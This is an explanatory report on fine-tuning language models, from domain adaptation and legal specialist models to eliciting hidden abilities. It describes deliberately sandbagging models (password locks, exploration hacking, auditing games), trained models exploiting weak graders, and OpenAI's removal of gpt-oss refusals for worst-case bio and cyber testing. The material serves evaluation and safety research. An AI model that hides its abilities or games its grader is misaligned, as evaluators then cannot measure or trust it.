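*Continued pre-training* resumes the model's original training on plain documents from the domain, such as textbooks or judgments, and supervised fine-tuning usually follows. The aim is to add knowledge and vocabulary, but the results vary. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), Christou and Tsoumakas gave a model with three billion weights extra pre-training on literary texts before fine-tuning it to identify relationships in fiction. They found no practically meaningful gain, though they tested only one model and one collection of texts. DatologyAI argues in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) that domain data help more when included in the original pre-training. In its experiments on chemistry, music and mathematical proofs, this cut the pre-training needed to reach a given level in the domain by a factor of up to 1.75. Only someone who pre-trains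 a model can follow this advice. The next best option is a full programme of further training on an open-weight model, which Thomson Reuters, a publisher of legal information, recommends over small-scale fine-tuning.

In *distillation*, a stronger model, the teacher, produces training data for a weaker one, the student. The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, often with its reasoning written out. If the teacher's probabilities for other tokens are available, the student can learn from those too. Christou and Tsoumakas describe earlier work in which Flan-T5, a small open model, learned from explanations written by a GPT model and then beat an unassisted GPT-3.5 at extracting relationships from text, despite having far fewer weights. Distillation is attractive where experts' time is expensive, because a teacher can label a hundred thousand documents overnight.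 However, the student also learns the teacher's mistakes, and a test that uses the same teacher's answers will score those mistakes as correct.

A *soft prompt* lies between prompting and training. A model first turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers. Soft-prompt training inserts a few extra lists that correspond to no actual word and adjusts them to lower the loss, while the model's weights stay frozen. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes using the number of inserted tokens to measure how far a behaviour is from what the model already does. A model with 70 million weights had a loss of 19.1 when asked to repeat a single token over and over. One soft token reduced the loss to 1.81, and four reduced it to 0.0004, so the model needed very little change to do the task. Nordby prefers soft prompts to LoRA for evaluation because LoRA alters the model's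 internal operation and might add a new ability. This is a difference of degree, since 64 trained tokens can also hold a fair amount of information. The method requires access to the weights and to the model's internal form of the input, so ordinary customers of a closed-weight model cannot use it.

### Losing other skills

Training on one kind of task can damage performance on others, because the same weights serve all of them and the loss measures only performance on the new examples. Researchers call severe cases *catastrophic forgetting*. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a copy fine-tuned on OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning problems. The copy's score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 94.4 to 77.8. Its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition fell from 70.7 to 53.3, although the new data were meant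 to teach reasoning. Its scores on school-level maths problems hardly fell. Qwen3-8B had already gone through extensive post-training by its developer, and the most likely explanation is that fine-tuning on the new examples partly overwrote the results of that better training.

This kind of damage is avoidable. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) reports fine-tuning two open-weight models on carefully filtered questions about German law. Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights went from 71.6 to 71.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and improved by two or three points on science questions. The other model barely changed. Trainers can also mix general examples into the data, train for less time or raise the drift penalty, but they will notice a loss only if they test for it. A hospital that tests its tuned model only on radiology reports would not find out if the model had become worse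 at arithmetic or less likely to refuse dangerous requests, which fine-tuning can also cause.

### Specialists against prompted general models

Many developers argue that fine-tuning is a waste of effort because the next general model will do the specialised task anyway. A fine-tuned model keeps the reasoning ability of its base model, while newer general models improve. By the time a firm has collected its examples, trained the model and tested it, a newer general model with a decent prompt may be better.

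Several studies from 2026 compared small fine-tuned models with prompted frontier models. Christou and Tsoumakas tested them on naming the relationship, such as "born in", between two marked people, places or things in a sentence. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) tested them on identifying which of four mental-health forums a Reddit post came from. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) compared them on scoring critical-thinking essays. Two of the scores below are *F1*, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect F1 is 1.

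| Study | Measure | Fine-tuned model | Prompted frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christou and Tsoumakas | F1, average of seven benchmarks | 0.83 (0.5 billion weights) | GPT-5.4: 0.69; Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.66 |
| Huynh and Pham | F1 on anxiety posts | 0.812 (3 billion weights) | GPT-5.6 Luna: 0.806; Claude Sonnet 5: 0.846 |
| *When Rubrics Change* | Accuracy of essay scores | 0.470 (8 billion weights) | GPT-5-mini: 0.492; GPT-5: 0.532 |

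In the relationship result, a fine-tuned model that runs on one consumer graphics card beat GPT-5.4 and Claude, two of the best commercial models, by a wide margin. The small model had trained on up to 200,000 examples, while the commercial models were given none and ran at their default reasoning effort. An answer also counted only if it matched the dataset's label exactly. An older type of language model that Christou and Tsoumakas trained on the same kind of data also beat both commercial models, and they conclude that the task data made the difference. They trained each model only once, so they do not claim that close results among their own models would hold in a second run.

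The same researchers found an even larger lead on literary texts, 0.833 against 0.578 for GPT-5.4, but most of it came from a collection that GPT-4o had labelled. On the collection that people had labelled, the lead was 0.92 to 0.83. Some of the larger lead may reflect training to reproduce GPT-4o's labelling patterns.

In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), this sort of task data mainly taught the model the classification scheme. The task was to sort documents into 51 subcategories and return the result in a fixed format. The tuned model beat the frontier models by 15 to 20 points on the main benchmark, but by only 7.4 points on real-world data. GPT-5 made up subcategory names of its own. The tuned model also beat its own base model, given a proper prompt, by 8.7 points at choosing the broad category and by 29.2 points at keeping to the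 subcategories.

That is enough for a company that needs its documents filed, but it is weak evidence that a model understands them. Huynh and Pham ran a check that more studies could copy. They noticed that 69% of the posts from the anxiety forum contained the word "anxiety" or a variant of it, so they deleted the names of all the conditions and tested again. The score of the fine-tuned model, which had trained on 9,997 posts, fell from 0.812 to 0.559, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 0.806 to 0.720. The small fine-tuned model had apparently learned to look for the names, although the study did not isolate the cause. A screening tool is most useful for people who have not yet put a name to their condition, and for them the frontier model would have been the better choice, even without fine-tuning.

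That experiment also understates what the frontier models can do. On 15% of posts, Luna's output matched none of the four labels, and Huynh and Pham counted those answers as wrong. Better instructions would probably recover some of them. To save money, they tested the two commercial models on 5,000 posts and the others on 9,167. The gap between the two commercial models' scores was larger than the gap between either one and the tuned model, so the result depended on which commercial model the tuned one was compared with. A 2025 study by Kermani and colleagues, which they discuss, avoided this problem by testing the same Llama model both ways on the same collection of posts. The model scored 0.74 with a prompt and 0.86 after fine-tuning, though the keyword problem probably inflates the 0.86 too.

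Familiarity with a test can also account for gains in reasoning. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) examines fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that reportedly scored an average of 27 points above the base model. After a short round of reinforcement learning made the models equally familiar with the task, the difference nearly disappeared. The fine-tuning had mostly elicited abilities the base model already had. Distillation from strong teachers seemed to be an exception, with improvements that lasted.

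These studies support a limited case against fine-tuning, which is that it adds least where the general model is already strong. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights improved from 22.2% to 60.5% at sorting bank customers' questions, while one with four billion gained little outside the particular business tasks it had trained on. The paper also found that fine-tuning could not supply knowledge of the world that the base model lacked. But a general model has no information about a company's private categories unless the company provides it. A prompt may be enough if the categories fit in one, but training is the obvious way to teach the model categories that exist only as a pattern in 50,000 past decisions.

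### Legal work and the case of Harvey

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, has tried nearly all of these options. In 2023 and 2024 it wanted a model that could answer research questions about case law. Prompting, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning had all fallen short, so it worked with OpenAI on a custom model. They started with Delaware case law and then expanded to the whole United States, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, by OpenAI's account. They combined further training on legal text with post-training and feedback from lawyers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), the model gave 83% more factual responses, and lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time.

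OpenAI published those figures to advertise its customisation service, and the announcement does not give the number of lawyers or questions. Even if the figures are right, they compare the model with GPT-4, which newer models soon overtook. According to Harvey (2025), by May 2025 seven models built into its software had beaten its original 2024 system on BigLaw Bench, the company's own test of legal tasks. Three of the seven came from companies other than OpenAI. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports scores on that test of about 60% for the general models of 2024 and about 90% for those of GPT-5's generation, none of them trained for Harvey. The comparison is indirect because these scores do not include the case-law model, but a firm that had spent its budget on 10 billion tokens of training in 2024 would have had reason to regret it a year later.

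Specialist models for Chinese law have had a similar history. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives two older ones average scores of 0.37 and 0.45 on a benchmark of Chinese judgments, against 0.75 for Google's general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro Preview. *LexRubric* (2026) also finds most legal models behind the frontier, and suggests their age as the likely reason. Newer specialists do better. The best model trained for *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* beat Gemini on the statutes part of that paper's benchmark, by 0.689 to 0.644. LegalOne-8B, built on a Qwen3 base model and described in *LegalOne* (2026), scored 65% in *LexRubric*, above several general models. *PoliLegalLM* (2026) reports a small lead for its own model, which has 30 billion weights and scored 60.95 on another Chinese benchmark, against 59.74 for a general Qwen3 model with 235 billion.

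Better general models make a particular fine-tuned model obsolete, often within a year or two, but they are also a better starting point for the next one if you are allowed to train them. Harvey came round to this view in 2026, two years after OpenAI showcased Harvey's custom model. In a Sequoia Capital talk, *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, explains why open-weight models have made post-training worthwhile for the first time.

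Harder tests also brought training back into use. In Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a model must produce finished legal work from a folder of documents, and a task counts as done only if the result meets every criterion. According to Harvey (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on BigLaw Bench and 2.5% on the new test in July 2026. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the 44 models in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an outside run on 120 unpublished tasks. It met 96.3% of the criteria but completed 27.1% of the tasks. These figures are compatible because a model that meets each criterion 96.3% of the time, independently, would complete a task with 35 criteria only about 27% of the time.

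Harvey has worked with two training companies on this benchmark, using reinforcement learning on open-weight models from Chinese developers:

- With Applied Compute, it trained GLM-5.1. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* reports that the share of criteria met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort settings.
- With Fireworks, it trained Kimi K3 into a model that Harvey calls Tenet. Fireworks AI says that Tenet completes almost twice as many held-out tasks as Kimi K3 did before the training, with no significant loss on tests of legal knowledge.

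Both reports come from companies that sell training, but comparing each model with its own base is the right test of what training added, and those gains are large. They are weaker evidence of a lasting lead over general models. Several newer general models met over 95% of the criteria in Vals AI's November run. That run used different software and scoring, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but the lead over GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 may not have lasted the year.

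### When the grader is weak

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a contract protects the client. Training a model for legal work therefore relies on another language model to apply the grading criteria, and reinforcement learning pushes the trained model towards whatever that grader rewards. If the grader gives credit for any memo that mentions the relevant statute, the model can learn to list many statutes without analysing any, which raises its score but makes its work worse. Harvey warns that a capable open-weight model can exploit weaknesses in the grader, the criteria or the surrounding software, and it examined the grader before training with Applied Compute.

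*LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests how well models judge which of several legal answers is best. The top model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored nearly 87 points. Most models fine-tuned as graders did worse than general ones, probably because good data on lawyers' preferences are scarce. Being good at legal tasks also did not reliably make a model good at judging them. Graders had particular trouble with drafting and extracting information, which make up much of a legal agent's work. A grader's error rate that would hardly matter in a one-off test becomes a serious problem in training, because the model being trained makes many thousands of attempts and training reinforces any that the grader wrongly scores too high.

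Applied Compute graded each piece of work three times in its evaluations and averaged the results. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as overrating long answers. Vals AI uses one judge from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, which helps if the two have different blind spots. It also found that the grading software had removed tracked changes from Word files before the judges read them, although some tasks asked for edits in that form. No choice of judge would have fixed this. In a test, the error lowers a good model's score by a few points, but in training it would have taught the model that marking up a contract properly earns no reward.

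## Does fine-tuning reveal abilities that prompting misses?

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses, and the gap is sometimes very wide, but the clearest evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to hide an ability. When an ordinary model scores 60% after fine-tuning, researchers can't tell how well the method worked, because they don't know whether the model could have reached 65% or 95%. When they have hidden the ability themselves, they know how much there is to find. However, the results may not carry over to ordinary models, because whatever keeps those models from showing an ability may work quite differently.

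### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues built *password-locked models*, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The experiment had four steps:

1. They took a capable model and, for most tasks, trained it further to make it as good at the task as they could.
2. They collected answers to the same kind of problem from a much weaker model.
3. They trained the capable model to give good answers when the prompt contained the password and to imitate the weaker model otherwise.
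4. They fine-tuned this locked model without using the password, and tested it on new problems.

The model's score with the password is the ceiling, and its score without the password, before step 4, is the floor. A perfect elicitation method would raise the score from the floor to the ceiling. The password was an innocuous sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which the researchers put before and after the problem. Most of the prompts that called for weak answers contained a wrong password, so the model had to learn that particular sentence rather than react to any odd text.

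| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Effect of fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion weights | Pythia, 1 billion | One demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance |
| Maths problems | DeepSeek Math, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | One demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion | A few demonstrations gave most of the gain, but the score stayed well below the ceiling |
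| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral, 7 billion | Pythia, 7 billion | A few hundred demonstrations recovered most of it |

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. One sample program cannot teach a model to program, so the locked model must still have had that skill in its weights. It only had to learn from the demonstration which of its two ways of answering to use.

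Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions needed more examples because the right letter out of four carries at most two bits of information, and a model can memorise it without changing how it answers anything else. A page-long worked solution is harder to memorise and demonstrates the desired behaviour at every token.

Fine-tuning on one area of a field could also reveal abilities in others. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this because an evaluator may have good demonstrations for only part of a field. They fine-tuned on 512 examples from a single area and tested on the others. In maths, this worked as well as training on examples from all areas, even when each area had its own password. On MMLU, the results depended on the subject.

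### Poor demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, so the results depend heavily on who wrote them. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an early open-weight model that often got things wrong, ended up better than Llama 7B but often far short of what they could do with the password. They probably did better than Llama 7B because its exact mistakes were too hard to copy. Adding more of these demonstrations did not raise the limit, because it only trained the models further to produce mediocre work.

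Correct demonstrations can also fall short if the model cannot imitate them well, which probably explains the third row of the table. When Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the reference explanations with ones written by the strong version of the same model, the score nearly reached the ceiling.

Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from tests like Anthropic's, which checked Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem gets worse as models improve, because if a model is better at a task than every available expert, nobody can write the demonstrations that would bring out its best work.

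Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the evaluator only needs to recognise a good answer. The simplest version the researchers tried was *expert iteration*. In each of 50 rounds, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing programs and explaining faults. It did much worse in maths, because the locked model had learned to imitate a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem.

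At a success rate of 5%, 640 attempts contain about 32 correct ones, half of the 64 used for training. At 0.1%, they contain fewer than one on average, so the model trains almost entirely on its own wrong attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a few demonstrations of middling quality could get training started. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on them, reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps than it did alone.

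A model could also keep its success rate low on purpose. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do roughly this, and found that reinforcement learning could fail to restore an ability that training on supervised examples quickly recovered.

### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with prompting and *activation steering*, two methods that don't change the model's weights. Activations are the numbers a model computes between input and output. To steer them, a researcher finds the direction in which they shift when the model behaves as desired, then pushes them in that direction while the model answers.

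Some of the models had ordinary password locks. Others also had *circuit breaking*, a kind of training that here diverts the activations into a useless state when the password is missing. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarise the results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on programming tasks, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

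Prompting probably fell behind on programming tasks because programs are long. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a good prompt has to bring out the model's better behaviour only once. A program can run to hundreds of tokens, and the lock acts on every one. If a prompt had a 99% chance of maintaining the better behaviour at each token, the model would get through a 300-token program without a lapse only about 5% of the time. Any weak code it had already written would also make more weak code likely. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which the model uses for every token.

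Le and colleagues dispute the verdict on steering. They argue that earlier attempts pushed the activations in the right direction but not to the right place. Their own method, *reference-grafting*, sets the position directly. If h is the list of activations at some layer, v the direction (with length 1) that separates honest answers from held-back ones, and t the position along v when the model answers honestly, the method replaces h with

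h − (h · v)v + t v

The first subtraction removes the model's existing position along v, and the last term adds the honest position. In one small Qwen model, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, another common technique, recovered only 26% of the hidden performance.

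Across eleven locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. Le and colleagues also tested grafting on three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44% in Gemma 2 9B. So the claim that steering fails on multiple-choice questions was too strong.

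The programming result has held up better. Grafting worked on three models that specialise in code but was unreliable on a general one. Le and colleagues had also built the locks themselves, and these seem fairly easy to undo. Grafting recovered nothing against circuit breaking, because the model diverts its activations again at every step.

Grafting also requires two things that few outsiders have: white-box access to the model, and recordings of its activations while it performs honestly. Two to five pairs of recordings can be enough, but an auditor who does not know the password must first get honest behaviour out of the model another way, such as with a better prompt or a few worked examples. An outsider who can only upload training data to a developer's service can fine-tune the model but cannot use grafting.

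### A test with larger models

The two original projects used models with roughly seven to nine billion weights, far smaller than those at the frontier. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, used Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. *Sandbagging* means hiding one's true ability in a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to work out which two. The sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, imitated an eight-billion-weight Llama unless they saw a password, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking exercises.

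The blue team first spent 160 person-hours studying the models without training them. It read transcripts, looked for signs of deception in the activations, and tried a range of prompts, including solved examples and Bible verses. Prompting mostly misled the team. Some honest models improved more than Cedar did, different models responded to different prompts, and the team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one. It judged only one of the five models correctly and recommended deploying only Cedar.

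In the second phase, the blue team had 80 person-hours and could fine-tune. Its main method was to train a model repeatedly on a single transcript of Claude solving a task from the test. This raised Cedar's score above the level it reached with the password, and the team correctly concluded that Cedar was hiding its ability. But the team classified only two of the five models correctly. It remained suspicious of one honest model because training improved that model's score by 10 percentage points. It got the other two wrong because it lacked the time to train another honest model or to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises, where a later run showed a gain of about 35 points.

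Fine-tuning can also improve a model in which nobody has hidden an ability, which reveals a natural elicitation gap, meaning ability that prompting missed. Training on one demonstration raised the ordinary eight-billion-weight Llama's score by 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The true gain may be somewhat lower, because the blue team kept the point in training with the biggest improvement on the test, and some of that improvement will have been luck.

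Fine-tuning also did more than unlock existing abilities. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from fine-tuning must have come from something else. At tic-tac-toe, a single demonstration raised most of the models' scores to nearly 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the transcript. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have wrongly reported a hidden ability to play the game.

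Taylor and colleagues also found that the effect does not always spread to other tasks. Training Cedar on one kind of task usually helped on the others, as Greenblatt and colleagues would have expected, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. This is probably because Oak was already making an honest effort on those tasks, so there was no poor effort for the demonstrations to correct. An evaluator who suspects a gap on one narrow task therefore needs demonstrations of that task, which may be hard to get for dangerous abilities.

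Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help either. Refusals disappeared, but the scores mostly fell. Earlier work, including *The Elicitation Game*, had some success with this approach. Taylor and colleagues think the training data in that work were closer to the test questions.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

All of these researchers planted the ability they were looking for, but OpenAI tested a model it was about to release. In August 2025 it was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss, and anyone who downloaded them could train the model for harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to do so themselves before the release. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They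 used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to remove the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, with suitable tools.

The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level of dangerous capability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide on safeguards. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals. They also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which are open-weight models from Chinese developers.

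In biology, the trained gpt-oss improved substantially on many tests. It still scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own tests except one, where it scored one point higher. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level. On simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps, all the models scored zero unless they received hints.

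It would be easy to credit the biology gains to biology training, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of them to other changes:

| Change | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | With browsing, accounted for most of the improvement | No benefit, because the model never refused these tasks |
| Web browsing | With the removal of refusals, accounted for most of the improvement | Gave useful information only 4% of the time |
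| Training on the domain | Some further gain, but still below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols | A slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Extra computation per question | Taking the most common of several answers did not help | Choosing among several possible next steps gave only minor gains |

Refusals had the largest effect. On one set of written biology questions, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts. That zero doesn't measure what the released model knows. Researchers can also get past refusals without fine-tuning. For the other models on that test, they used prompts designed to do this, with repeated sampling.

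In cybersecurity, the model had little hidden ability for training to bring out. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and giving up on promising ideas too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on these general skills, and further training on hacking exercises barely helped. Supervised fine-tuning on successful runs from a stronger model did not help.

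Repeated attempts were a separate matter. The formula for k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is too optimistic when a model tends to fail the same way each time, so Wallace and colleagues fitted a modified version,

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

in which α allows for the similarity between attempts. With α = 0.5, for instance, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. On their fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. That might suit someone working undisturbed on a copy of the target, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

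The study is good evidence that a competent team gained little from extra cyber training with the tools it used in 2025, but weaker evidence that no team could gain much. The researchers had full access to the weights and some of the best training methods in the industry. However, they acknowledge that their training sets were small and patchy, that their scaffolds were basic, and that more elaborate scaffolds had helped in other people's work. A better scaffold might prevent several of the failures they list.

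The comparison with other open-weight models is flawed in a different way. Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. They acknowledge that this makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step forward than it was. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, overestimating that step is safer than underestimating it.

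*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* originally said that its results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release. Its revised abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, instead concludes that the net new harm from the release is limited.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI had outsiders, including METR, examine the method before the release. According to METR's October 2025 account, it read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini, and then questioned the researchers. It did not train or test gpt-oss. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask the reviewers to assess whether releasing the weights was wise.

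METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had already passed the expert level on the other three biology tests, so a model's ProtocolQA score could decide whether OpenAI rated it "High". METR asked for training data closer to that test, and OpenAI added some. METR also asked for checks on the test itself, since an earlier version had overstated performance. OpenAI corrected the test and reran all the models. Another urgent request was to report how many failures were refusals and how many reflected a lack of ability. Without that breakdown, the score of zero on the written biology questions would have been impossible to interpret.

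OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. METR considers five of the six urgent ones implemented, which is a little generous in one case. METR had asked to see how scores in both biology and cybersecurity changed with more computation, but it says OpenAI provided this for only one evaluation.

The sixth was a request for clear criteria for rating a model "High", which METR considers only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that the rating is a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. Outsiders can therefore see that the trained gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to the level at which OpenAI would have acted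 differently.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that it removed a comparison of the draft with the published paper at OpenAI's request.

### From artificial locks to natural gaps

Fine-tuning easily recovers abilities that researchers have hidden in small models, but there are several reasons to doubt that it will also recover whatever abilities a frontier model fails to show.

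A password lock may be unusually easy to break. Le and colleagues found that in their models it worked much like a switch, which one example can be enough to flip. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on a few *weak* answers slightly raised the score on two of their four tasks, which suggests that almost any disturbance loosened the lock a little. When they built the lock into a tiny model from the start of its training instead of adding it afterwards, unlocking it took two to four times as much data, though still not much.

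In most of the experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained the model to do the task well shortly before hiding the skill. A real model might have read only a few scattered papers about a laboratory technique and never practised answering questions on it. Its knowledge could be in the weights and still take far more than one example to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues state that their results are less informative about unintentional gaps like this than about deliberate sandbagging.

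In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue that, even for sandbagging, eliciting abilities from a weakly locked model mostly shows that the lock was weak. They note that further training easily unlocks password-locked models, and they built more resistant models to test elicitation methods more rigorously. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from locked models than from a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Testing models with 70 billion weights instead of seven billion does not answer this objection, because the larger models had the same kind of lock.

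Evidence from models without deliberately hidden abilities is more relevant, but it is scarcer and mixed. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* (2026) reports one of the largest gains, from fine-tuning three open-weight models to judge whether code is secure. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct verdicts from 4.8% to 96.6% for the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, from 1.1% to 78.9% for DeepSeek Coder, and from 5.9% to 43.7% for StarCoder2.

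According to the paper, fine-tuning helped the models organise their evidence and present it in the requested form, so this result does not show a twentyfold increase in the first model's understanding of security. On one check of how often it quoted the evidence it had received, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 57.4% both before and after fine-tuning. Even so, anyone who had tested only the original models would have badly underestimated them.

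This kind of gap probably shrinks as models improve, since larger models are much better at following instructions about format. The cyber results for gpt-oss also suggest this. Further training added almost nothing to this far more capable model, which its developer had already trained thoroughly and which did not refuse the tasks. On this evidence, fine-tuning helps most when something fairly simple blocks an answer the model could already give, such as a refusal, a misunderstood format or an artificial lock. Developers of frontier models have strong commercial reasons to remove most of these obstacles before release, except refusals, which they add deliberately.

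That leaves open how much fine-tuning would reveal in fields that get less attention from developers. OpenAI had been training for general skill with tools and code. The result might differ in veterinary pathology or the tax law of a small country, where the gain could come as much from teaching the model new skills as from eliciting ones it already had. Donoway and colleagues point out that the two cannot be distinguished by the starting score alone.

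In a direct test, two teams would work on tasks from such a field with the same current frontier model. Both would have the best prompts, tools and computing budget they could use, and one would also fine-tune the model. None of these studies did this with a closed-weight frontier model. Outsiders could run the test only on a model that its developer allows them to train.

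## Which frontier models can outsiders train, and why do developers restrict it?

At the end of 2026, ordinary customers cannot train the newest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Google comes closest, since it lets them train a smaller model released in September. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In July, the only Anthropic model that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, listed as trainable was a version of Claude from March 2024. Anyone who wants to choose the training method and keep the resulting weights has to start from an open-weight model.

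### What each developer allows

The table shows which models outsiders can train at the start of December 2026. The entries come from OpenAI's retirement schedule and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), both as of November. The list of trainable Claude models comes from AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, as of July.

| Developer | Newest model customers can train | Newest model on sale | Method | Who can use it |
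|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Supervised fine-tuning | Organisations that were already using a fine-tuned model, until 6 January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | Gemini 4 Neon (November 2026) | Supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement fine-tuning on the older Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google Cloud customers generally |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Supervised fine-tuning | AWS customers, in one US region |

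Google made supervised fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October: 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite. It added 3.8 Flash on 20 November, eleven weeks after releasing it. All four belong to Google's faster, cheaper lines. In October and November Google also began selling four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) without announcing tuning for any of them. So outsiders can't train Argon, which led the Vals AI test of legal work, although they can prompt it.

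Google let customers train Gemini 2.5 Pro, from its stronger line of models, but they lost that option in the move to Gemini 3. In April 2026, a customer wrote on Google's developer forum, in *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, that their live service ran on tuned copies of 2.5 Pro. Google planned to shut that model down on 17 June and had not yet opened any Gemini 3 model for supervised training. If Google kept to that date, the trainable successor, a Flash model, became generally available four months after the shutdown.

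Some customers got access earlier through previews, but Google had to approve them first. In *Allowlist request*, a developer asked in June for approval to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for live interviews. They could get no further improvement by changing the prompt, and their account offered only the 2.5 models for training. Reinforcement fine-tuning is available on even fewer models. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed only Gemini 3.5 Flash in June, and in September Google Cloud still described reinforcement fine-tuning in its web console as a preview.

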